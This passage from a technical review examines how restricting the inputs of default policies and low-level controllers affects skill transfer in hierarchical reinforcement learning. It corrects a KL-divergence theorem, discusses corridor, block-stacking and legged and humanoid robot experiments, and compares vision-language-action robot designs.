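The proof in the appendix treats π₀(a|h) as the average of π₀(a|h,u) over u and applies Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. But the KL divergence contains the negative logarithm of the default's probability, which reverses the inequality. For a fixed target distribution π(·|b), Jensen's inequality therefore gives ≥ where the theorem has ≤.

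The junction from earlier is a counterexample to the printed theorem. Suppose the goal is on the left and the agent turns left 90% of the time. A default that doesn't receive the goal turns each way half the time, so the agent diverges from it by 0.53 bits. For a default that does receive the goal, the divergence is zero when its input is "left" and 2.54 bits when its input is "right". The average over the two inputs is 1.27 bits, but the theorem would require it to be at most 0.53 bits.

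Redrawing u while holding the agent's situation fixed is a mistake because u is part of that situation. As a result, the default policy receives a different goal from the agent's in half the draws.

The intended claim does hold if both sides are averages over situations that actually occur and each default is the best predictor for its inputs. Write π̄(a|h) for the agent's average behaviour given h, and π̄(a|h,u) for its average behaviour given both. These are the best defaults, and the difference between their average divergences is

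E[ log π(a|b)/π̄(a|h) ] − E[ log π(a|b)/π̄(a|h,u) ] = E[ log π̄(a|h,u)/π̄(a|h) ].

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the action and u given h, which is never negative. At the junction, it equals the 0.53 bits calculated earlier.

An additional input thus improves the best possible default policy to the extent that it helps predict the agent's actions beyond what the other inputs predict. A network trained on limited data can fall short of that policy, and an extra input may then make its predictions worse.

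Both theorems measure information, but neither shows how to weigh better imitation against added covariate shift. If an input improved imitation by half a bit and added 2 bits of covariate shift, the designer would still need experiments to decide whether to include it.

### Corridors and blocks

In Salter and colleagues' first domain, five corridors meet at a hallway, and the agent must traverse some of them in a given order. A corridor counts as traversed once the agent has walked its six steps to the end and back. A scripted policy supplied 4,000 demonstrations, each covering two corridors in random order. One of the two new tasks used two corridors but gave a reward of 1 only when the agent had finished both. The other used four corridors and gave a reward of 1 for each half corridor, for a maximum of 8.

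In the second domain, a simulated robot arm stacks blocks of different masses, with lighter blocks on top of heavier ones. The script supplied 17,500 demonstrations with two blocks. The new task was to stack all four, with a reward of 1 for each correctly placed block.

The agent's high-level controller received the task label and a history of observations and actions, and sent one of ten commands. The low-level controller received the command and the current observation. Both learned to imitate the script. At the same time, several high-level defaults with different inputs learned to predict the high-level controller's commands without influencing it. Because all the defaults learned from the same agent, this compares their inputs more cleanly than training a separate agent with each default would.

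For the new tasks, Salter and colleagues froze the low-level controller and the default. They then trained a new high-level controller by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing from the default. The table gives average returns over seven runs.

| Input to the high-level default | Two corridors (maximum 1) | Four corridors (maximum 8) | Four blocks (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
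| One step of history | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Ten steps of history | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Twenty steps of history | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Learned mask over twenty steps | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |
| No default | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |

In all three tasks, one step of history was better than none and better than ten or twenty. The differences were largest on the two-corridor task, where the agent receives no reward until it finishes. Agents that learned from scratch scored almost nothing on any of the tasks, even with a million steps of experience, compared with 150,000 for the agents in the table.

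The first step of history helps so much because the agent passes each point in a corridor twice, once in each direction. A default that receives only the current observation cannot tell which way the agent is heading, so it gives equal probability to going deeper and turning back. An agent that follows this default wanders at random and reaches the end of the corridor on only about one visit in six. The two-corridor task takes at least 24 steps and the episode ends after 30, so the agent has almost no time to wander.

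If the default policy sees the previous action, it can keep the agent moving in the same direction, as Distral's shared policy did in its corridor. The agent then explores whole corridors. If it never repeats a corridor, there are 20 possible ordered pairs, and it will pick the right one by chance about once in 20 episodes. This is frequent enough to learn from, since the training budget allows about 5,000 episodes.

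More history lowered performance on the two-corridor task even though the demonstrations covered every order of two corridors. The shift therefore probably comes from the new high-level controller rather than from the task. This controller starts with random weights and produces clumsy sequences unlike those of the script, and a default with twenty steps of history receives twenty steps of this unfamiliar behaviour.

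This explanation fits the sequential navigation experiments of Tirumala and colleagues, where memory clearly helped. Their new policy started as a copy of the default, so its early behaviour resembled the training data.

### Testing the explanation

To test whether covariate shift caused the poor results, Salter and colleagues started the new task with a pretrained high-level controller instead of a random one, which makes the agent's early behaviour closer to the demonstrations. If covariate shift is the problem, the defaults with the most inputs should benefit most. The table shows the increase in return and how far the original agent's commands diverged from each default after the first stage of training.

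| Input to the high-level default | Divergence, corridors | Divergence, blocks | Gain, two corridors | Gain, four corridors | Gain, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| One step of history | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Ten steps of history | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| Twenty steps of history | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
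| No default | – | – | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The divergences fall as the inputs grow, as the corrected second theorem predicts. Most of the improvement in the corridors comes from the first step of history, and going from ten steps to twenty adds almost nothing. The last ten steps therefore increase exposure to shift but improve imitation very little.

On the two-corridor task, the gains rise steadily with the amount of history, which supports the covariate-shift explanation. On the four-corridor task, they follow no clear order, and the standard deviations are between about 0.2 and 0.3. Salter and colleagues attribute the weaker trend to the more frequent rewards, which guide learning without much help from the default.

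The gains in this test are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, an agent that scores 0.80 out of 1 can gain at most 0.20, so the defaults with more history had more room to improve. Second, pretraining also helps for reasons unrelated to the default. On the stacking task, the agent gained 0.49 even without a high-level default whose inputs could shift.

Even with the pretrained controller, the default with twenty steps of history reached only 0.43 on the two-corridor task. Salter and colleagues suggest that the critic, which starts untrained on the new task, soon pushes the agent into unfamiliar behaviour again.

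### Learning the mask

A designer can let training select the amount of history instead of choosing it by hand. Salter and colleagues do this with a method called APES ("Attentive Priors for Expressive and Transferable Skills"). The default receives twenty steps of history, and a learned mask m multiplies each input by a number between 0 and 1. An ordinary mask uses only 0 and 1, and the designer fixes these values in advance.

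Training adjusts the mask to help the default predict the agent's commands, while subtracting a penalty proportional to the mask's entropy:

objective = ( KL-regularized objective ) − α_m H(m).

The entropy H(m) is high when the mask spreads its weight evenly over many inputs and low when it concentrates it on a few. The default therefore keeps an input only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the added entropy. The researchers chose α_m from three values by comparing prediction error and entropy on the original tasks, so they needed no results from the new tasks.

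In the corridors, the entropy was 2.08 for the unmasked default with twenty steps of history and 0.26 for the learned mask. The base-10 logarithm of 120 is 2.08, which fits an even spread over 120 inputs, with five observed numbers and one action at each of twenty steps. An entropy of 0.26 corresponds to an even spread over about two inputs. For the blocks, the entropy fell from 2.26 to 1.20, or from 180 inputs to about 16. With the learned mask, the divergences were 0.16 in the corridors and 0.49 for the blocks, close to those of the unmasked defaults with ten steps of history.

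In the corridors, the mask put most of its weight on the latest action and some on the current observation. The observation matters at the end of a corridor, where the agent has to turn round instead of repeating its last action. In the stacking task, the mask put less weight on older actions. The weight declined especially fast for opening and closing the gripper, and the gripper's position got no weight.

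The stacking result depends partly on which inputs the researchers had already removed by hand. According to the appendix, no reused module received the task label or the block positions. The default could not have relied on those positions, so the mask's emphasis on actions is less surprising than it first appears. The blocks also always started in the same places around the target, which presumably let the low-level controller reach for them without observing them. A task with random starting positions would be a harder test of this set of inputs.

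The learned mask had the highest return on every task, but its lead over one step of history was modest: 0.12 on two corridors, 0.70 on four corridors and 0.23 on the blocks. Its lead over the unmasked twenty-step default was far larger. In these domains, the mask's main benefit is that a designer does not need to try several history lengths on the new task.

A learned mask, like a penalty on an input, offers less protection than a fixed mask, because if the mask multiplies an input by 0.01, the next layer can undo this with a large weight. Salter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't strictly apply to a soft mask, although many of their mask's values were close to zero.

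The mask can also keep the wrong inputs, because training removes those that add little to prediction on the old tasks, which are not necessarily those that will change on the new one. If the colour of a wall reliably indicated which way to turn during training, the mask would keep it, and the default policy would fail once someone repainted the wall. The designer still has to provide varied training tasks or remove such inputs by hand.

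### Inputs and the shape of the default

The default needs the right inputs, but it must also be able to represent the resulting behaviour. At the hallway, the best default favours five corridors, so its action distribution needs several separate peaks. Salter and colleagues compared two-level and flat defaults, giving both a single step of history.

| Default with one step of history | Penalty applies to | Two corridors | Four corridors |
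|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | Commands | 0.80 | 6.33 |
| Two-level | Actions | 0.75 | 5.65 |
| Flat | Actions | 0.06 | 4.42 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the default's shape, because both penalize actions and neither reuses the old low-level controller. The flat default often left the agent standing still at the hallway, the same problem as with the Gaussian default that was centred between left and right.

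Penalising commands instead of actions made only a small difference. Salter and colleagues concluded that hierarchy may be unnecessary if the default policy can represent a distribution with several peaks in another way. In their analysis, hierarchy does not add to the covariate shift, because the shift depends on the default policy's inputs and not on how it processes them.

### What these experiments leave open

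All these comparisons change the inputs of the high-level default. In every two-level version, the low-level controller received the current observation and the command, so the results do not show how much to withhold from it. Salter and colleagues left the choice of inputs between the two levels to future work.

The scripted demonstrations may have made long histories look worse. An agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes, and a default trained alongside it receives histories that contain them. The script made almost no mistakes. To add variety, the researchers let the learner choose about 10% of the actions during data collection while still recording the script's action as the correct one.

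The seven runs in the results also use the same pretrained model, the best of four. Their spread therefore reflects variation in learning the new task but not in pretraining, where the researchers observed very little variation.

Salter and colleagues present several rows as versions of earlier methods. For example, the default with twenty steps represents Tirumala and colleagues' 2020 agents. These versions use the same imitation stage and set of ten commands as APES, so the results compare choices of input rather than rank the original methods.

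### Defaults that receive only past actions

The learned mask's emphasis on recent actions is consistent with concurrent work by Bagatella and colleagues. They use the term "state-free prior" for a default that receives past actions but no information about the current state. These priors helped a robot arm on new tasks where defaults that received the state could stop helping, and the previous action alone provided most of the benefit.

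They also measured how well a state-free prior explores before any learning on the new task. They ran 20 trajectories of 500 steps in each of two environments. In an empty two-dimensional room, the prior covered 96% of the space, compared with 33% for uniformly random actions and 88% for a hand-designed exploration method. For the robot arm, the figures were 36%, 14% and 27%. One previous action is therefore enough information to produce sustained movement.

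The ranking changed when Bagatella and colleagues trained the defaults on expert demonstrations of a harder task, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Only the defaults with access to the state made progress on that task or on pushing an object, which involves similar states. The state-free prior failed at both because it could not respond to the object's position. This matches the earlier finding that a walker's default should receive the position of the box it has to push.

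Averaged over all the new tasks, however, the state-free prior did about as well as the others, because its robustness on unfamiliar tasks made up for its failures on similar ones. A default that received both the state and the previous action did worse than one that received only the state, although it had done better than the state-only default after training on reaching. Whether a set of inputs is too large can therefore depend on the training task.

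Removing the state protects the prior against changes in what the agent observes, but not against shifts in past actions, because the prior still assumes that an action has the same effect as before. In a further test on simulated walking and swimming bodies, the researchers reversed the order of the numbers in each action before the simulator applied it. The state-free prior lost about as much performance as a prior that received the state.

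How much to withhold also depends on how easily the agent can disregard the default. If the agent can abandon a misleading default, the default can receive more inputs. Bagatella and colleagues mix the default's actions with the policy's, using a weight on the default that depends on the state. Training raises this weight where the critic predicts more reward from the default's actions than from the policy's, and lowers it where the critic predicts less. By the end of training, the weight approached 0 on tasks that the agent solved and 1 on tasks that it did not. With this scheme, even the defaults that received the state did better on average on new tasks than a method that builds the default permanently into the agent's actions.

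### How widely a skill applies and how good it can be

A related trade-off appears in work that does not use default policies. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) study state abstractions, which treat several states as one. They posted the paper in April 2026, but the research ended in June 2021, so it is not a response to the later experiments.

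An abstraction's transfer cover is the set of states in the new task that match an abstract state from the old one, where the agent can reuse what it learned. Its transfer value is how good the best policy can be if it has to act the same way in all the states that the abstraction merges. Merging more states can increase the cover, but the merged states may require different actions.

Vereecken and colleagues proved that if one abstraction has a strictly higher transfer value than another, it distinguishes at least two states that the other merges. Merging more states therefore never raises the transfer value, although it may leave it unchanged when the same action is best in all the merged states. They concluded that, except in trivial cases, no abstraction can maximise both cover and value.

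This result bears more directly on performance than the first theorem of Salter and colleagues, because it concerns the reward that the best available policy can earn. It is narrower in one respect, because here a learned behaviour applies to a new state only if that state has the same abstract state as an old one, whereas a neural network can also generalise to similar inputs.

Vereecken and colleagues describe a state by predictions of what would follow from different sequences of actions, such as whether going left and then down reaches the goal. This description keeps information about the goal, but in a form that means the same thing in every task. Like Konidaris and Barto's agent-space, it is an alternative to withholding an input. The predictions guarantee optimal transfer only in tasks where a fixed plan can do as well as a policy that reacts to events.

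A set of 660 small grid tasks, with 2,544 states in total, illustrates the trade-off. Each task had six cells, up to two of them blocked. Predictions for sequences of up to six moves reduced the states to 370 abstract states, and predictions for up to three moves reduced them to 217. The shorter predictions allow more reuse, but they can merge states in which the best moves differ.

Vereecken and colleagues propose dividing a task into skills, each of which needs less information than the whole. For example, two mazes may contain similar vertical corridors but have no matching states when the predictions cover the whole task. When the predictions cover only the walk up the corridor, every state in one corridor has a match in the other, and a skill learned in the first transfers completely. They report that skills learned this way from demonstrations considerably sped up learning on unseen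 tasks.

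## Evidence from physical robots

Designers of physical robots may withhold an input from the low-level controller for reasons mostly unrelated to reuse. The robot may have no sensor for it, or the large network that interprets images and language may run too slowly to keep a body balanced. Success without the input shows that the design works on hardware. To show that withholding the input helped, researchers would also have to test the same robot with it. The block-stacking arm described earlier was not tested both ways, and neither were most of the robots below.

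### Animal and human movements on hardware

In *Imitate and Repurpose*, Bohez, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2022) trained low-level controllers for ANYmal, a large four-legged robot, and OP3, a small humanoid. They used Merel and colleagues' encoder-decoder method, with the decoder as the low-level controller. ANYmal learned from about 2.5 hours of dog movement and OP3 from about 1.5 hours of human walking and running.

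The low-level controller receives the command, the joint positions, the target positions it has set for the joints, and readings of acceleration, rotation and tilt. It does not receive the recording or, on later tasks, the target speed or the position of a ball. It also does not receive the exact state of the simulated body, which only the value network receives during training. Withholding the recording and the task inputs makes the controller reusable, and withholding the exact state lets it run on the robot's noisy sensors.

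Bohez and colleagues also restricted which information reaches the memory inside the low-level controller. This memory helps the controller adapt to differences between simulated and real bodies, but if it included past commands, the controller could overfit to the command sequences in the recordings. The part with memory therefore receives only proprioception, and another part combines its output with the current command. Salter and colleagues found a similar problem with long histories.

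For each new task, Bohez and colleagues froze the low-level controller and trained a new high-level controller in simulation. The high-level controller received a desired forward, sideways and turning speed for the walking task, and the positions of a ball and a moving target for the dribbling task. The reward depended only on how well the robot matched the desired speed in walking, or how close the ball was to the target in dribbling.

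The real ANYmal completed every walking trial without falling. It dribbled the ball accurately with its front and hind legs, although the recordings it was trained on showed mostly walking and turning. The real OP3 was less reliable. It sometimes became unstable when a person steered it with a joystick, and it dribbled erratically because the cameras tracked the ball poorly.

When trained to walk without the frozen controller or any other regularization, ANYmal moved erratically and unsafely. With the same settings, it also failed to learn the task on hilly ground. But removing the controller also removes the recorded movements, the hierarchy, the command penalty and the restricted inputs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the inputs. None of the main experiments gave the low-level controller the target speed or the ball's position. The ball's position would have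 been difficult to test as an input because there was no ball during imitation, so the controller could not have learned to use it.

They did vary the command penalty, in simulation. With little or no penalty during imitation, the low-level controller generally worked poorly when reused. A weight of 0.3 worked much better, but only if they increased the penalty after the controller had first been allowed to imitate the recordings. During reuse, a stronger penalty made walking smoother and reduced the current drawn by the motors, but the robot responded more slowly to changes in the desired speed. With too strong a penalty, it did not respond to the desired speed at all. Like the results for the simulated humanoid of Merel and colleagues, these results support limiting the command but do not test the mask.

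### A low-level controller without the terrain map

Sun, Shafiee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Hierarchical Control*, gave the low-level controller no view of the ground. Their design shows another way to use a frozen controller, but they tested it on a simulated Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, and left hardware tests to future work.

The low-level controller, the spinal policy, adjusts four oscillators that set the rhythm and step length of the legs. It receives proprioception, foot contacts and the desired speed. The high-level controller, the descending modulation policy, receives the same inputs plus a map of terrain heights at 187 points in front of the robot. It adds a correction to the position of each foot instead of sending a command to the spinal policy.

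Sun and colleagues trained the spinal policy on flat ground, froze it, and then trained the descending policy on stairs, platforms, gaps and uneven ground. On flat ground, the terrain map would have been the same everywhere, so the spinal policy could have learned nothing useful from it. On stairs, the map would have contained values the frozen policy had never encountered. Leaving the map out of the spinal policy's inputs avoids this covariate shift, although joint angles and other inputs can still change.

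In ten trials, the simulated robot crossed uneven ground, 18 cm stairs, obstacles up to 30 cm high and gaps up to 25 cm long without falling. Freezing the spinal policy does not limit this robot in the way it limited the walker in the earlier gap experiment, because the descending policy can move the feet directly. On flat ground, the robot kept its speed when the researchers switched off the descending policy for five seconds.

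They also delayed the robot's sense of balance for one policy at a time. With a 30-millisecond delay in the spinal policy, the robot succeeded in all five trials on each of six terrains. With the same delay in the descending policy, it succeeded on flat ground but failed every trial on stairs, obstacles and gaps. The spinal policy may be more robust because it acts through oscillators, which change gradually. Since no version of the spinal policy received the terrain map, the test does not show whether withholding the map contributed to this robustness.

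### Football with nothing hidden from the acting network

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained OP3 to play one-against-one football with no separate low-level controller in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A single network sets the targets for all 20 joints, 40 times a second. It receives proprioception, the robot's velocity, the positions of the goals, and the positions and velocities of the ball and the opponent.

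The researchers first trained one policy to get up from the ground and another to score against an opponent that falls over almost immediately. They then trained the final agent against earlier copies of itself, while a KL penalty pulled it towards the scoring policy when it was upright and towards the get-up policy when it was not. The update maximised

(1 − λ) E[ Q(a) ] − λ KL( π ‖ π_skill ),

where Q(a) is the value of an action and π_skill is the relevant skill policy. With λ = 1, the agent only imitates the skill, and with λ = 0, it learns only from reward. Training reduced λ to zero once the predicted return passed a threshold. Unlike the pull of a default policy with restricted inputs, this one therefore disappeared once the agent was good enough. It may still have had a lasting effect, since the finished agent got up in much the same way each time.

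The real OP3 robot got up and scored within ten seconds in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation. It walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 with a hand-designed controller. These results are strong evidence against the idea that an agile robot needs a low-level controller with restricted inputs. They do not show that full information is better, because the comparison was with a hand-designed controller rather than a learned hierarchy.

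Access to the opponent's position affected how the robot walked. It took an average of 30 short steps to approach an opponent who had the ball, but 20 longer steps when the opponent was away from the ball. A low-level controller without the opponent's position could make this adjustment only if the command specified it. Haarnoja and colleagues trained as few skills in advance as possible so that the agent could find behaviour suited to each situation.

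The two skills were still necessary. Without them, agents rewarded only for goals rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg, while agents with the full set of rewards and penalties learned to get up but then stood still. The simulated football players of Liu and colleagues also rolled when trained without the default policies learned from drills. In both cases, earlier skills made exploration easier, but the OP3 result shows that the final policy can observe the game and still benefit from them.

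The training did include one information asymmetry, the helper arrangement described at the start. The critic, but not the acting network, received a number identifying the current opponent, because the value of a situation depends on how good the opponent is.

Bohez and colleagues used the same model of robot, but comparing the two studies would not isolate the effect of hiding information, because the tasks, training data and preparation for hardware all differed. Preparation alone can determine the outcome. Haarnoja and colleagues found that agents trained without random pushes and variations in the simulated body fell every step or two on the real robot.

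### Fast and slow systems

Many recent general-purpose robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movement. Some of these models have a slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part that produces actions. These parts are often called System 2 and System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow and fast thinking.

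*Helix*, which the robotics company Figure announced in 2025, controls a humanoid's upper body, including individual fingers. The high-level controller, System 2, combines camera images, the position of the hands and the instruction into a command vector. The low-level controller, System 1, is a much smaller network that receives the instruction only through this vector but gets information about the robot's surroundings directly from camera images. It produces 200 actions a second, which leaves only 5 milliseconds per action, so speed alone is enough reason to keep language processing out of System 1.

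Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that adds a System 0, which handles balance, contact and coordination 1,000 times a second. System 1 sets joint targets for the whole body 200 times a second. This resembles the division of labour in the simulated walkers, but the different roles and speeds do not show that System 0's inputs are restricted. A module responsible for balance could also receive images or a goal.

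*GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia's open model for humanoid robots, also joins a vision-language module to a separate action module. The action module is a diffusion transformer, a network that produces its output by gradually removing noise. In such a design, if the vision-language module's output preserves most of the detail in the images and the instruction, the action module lacks little information even without direct access to either.

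*Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit example of hiding the instruction from the low-level controller. In its method, DASL, a slow policy uses the instruction and occasional observations to choose from a learned list of skills. The fast policy receives every observation, its own past actions and the chosen skill, but not the instruction. It learns by imitating demonstrations.

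The table compares these fast controllers with the legged ones. DASL's rate is its measured speed on a simulated benchmark, and the other rates are the intended control rates.

| Module that acts | Information about the surroundings | Direct information about the task | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohez and colleagues, low-level controller | None | None | 50 (ANYmal), 33 (OP3) |
| Sun and colleagues, spinal policy (simulation) | Foot contacts | Desired speed | 100 |
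| Haarnoja and colleagues, single network | Ball, opponent and goals | Ball, opponent and goals | 40 |
| Helix, System 1 | Camera images | None | 200 |
| DASL, fast policy | Camera images or object states | None | About 14 |

The fast parts of Helix and DASL receive much more information than the walkers' low-level controllers because they handle objects, and a hand cannot grasp a cup reliably without some way to locate it. The box-pushing experiments led to a similar choice of inputs. Other developers, including Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence, have also built hierarchical robot models.

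The need for speed explains some of these restrictions better than others. Helix needs a small, fast network because it acts 200 times a second. The football network had only 25 milliseconds per action and often missed this deadline on its ordinary processor, yet it received the full state of the game. The ball and opponent add only a few numbers to its input, which require little computation compared with a large language model.

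### What happens when the fast policy lacks the instruction

DASL's slow policy usually chooses from 20 skills and holds each choice for 2 to 20 steps, depending on the task. Each choice can carry up to 4.3 bits. The LOReL benchmark, where a simulated arm operates a drawer and a tap and moves mugs, has six basic tasks, and identifying one takes only 2.6 bits. A single choice of skill can therefore identify the task for the fast policy, which could then learn a separate routine for each task even though it never receives the instruction. The short list of skills limits how much information the command can carry, but not enough on this benchmark to force DASL to share skills between tasks.

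Chen and colleagues compared DASL with two methods that provide context for the mask's effect. Lang DT is a single network that receives the instruction, the observations and its past actions. LISA is an earlier two-level method in which the low-level controller receives a skill instead of the instruction. The table gives average success rates on two simulated benchmarks.

| Benchmark and observations | Lang DT | LISA | DASL |
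|---|---|---|---|
| LOReL, object states | 34% | 11% | 54% |
| LOReL, camera images | 18% | 30% | 50% |
| CALVIN, robot and scene states | 12% | 10% | 48% |

Both LISA and DASL hide the instruction from the acting policy, but only DASL outperformed Lang DT in every row. LISA did better than Lang DT with images, much worse with object states and about the same on CALVIN. So hiding the instruction was not enough to produce a good policy. Chen and colleagues attribute LISA's failures to codebook collapse, in which training leaves most skills unused. Some results for the other methods come from earlier papers, so the comparison is not completely uniform.

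LOReL also tests whether a robot can follow instructions with unfamiliar words. A fast policy that never receives the instruction cannot connect a movement to a particular phrase, so hiding the instruction might make the system more robust. With object states, Lang DT's success rate fell from 50% on familiar instructions to 17% when both the noun and the verb were new, while DASL's fell from 62% to 46%. With images, LISA's rate fell from 40% to 20%, even though its mask hides the instruction from the fast policy. The slow policy still has to interpret the new words, and if it chooses the wrong skill, the fast policy cannot correct the mistake without the instruction.

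The main ablation supports other parts of DASL. Chen and colleagues started from LISA and added their components in stages. The following success rates are for LOReL with object states.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LISA | 19% |
| LISA with a new representation of skills | 28% |
| The same, with the slow policy choosing less often | 38% |
| New representation and a diffusion loss, without slower choices | 32% |
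| All three changes (DASL) | 58% |

The diffusion loss trains the model to recover a sequence of observations and skills after noise is added, which encourages different skills to represent different behaviour. The combination helped more than expected from the separate gains. The fast policy did not receive the instruction in any of these versions, so the 39-point rise must come from the other changes. LISA scored 19% here but 11% in the broader comparison, so small differences between the versions are probably weak evidence.

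DASL and LISA were both much faster than SkillDiffuser, another two-level method, which produced about 2 actions a second. DASL was not faster than LISA, which produced about 16 actions a second with object states. SkillDiffuser repeats its diffusion process while the robot is acting, whereas DASL uses diffusion only during training, so DASL's speed advantage over SkillDiffuser came mainly from removing that computation.

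Chen and colleagues also tested DASL on a physical arm with a fixed camera. They supplied 140 demonstrations of opening a drawer, closing it, picking up a banana, and two combinations of these actions, with only ten demonstrations for each combination. Over ten trials per category, DASL had a clearly higher average success rate than LISA and could carry out the combined instructions. These trials show that DASL's design works on hardware, but they don't test the effect of hiding the instruction, because the policy that moves the arm doesn't receive it in either method.
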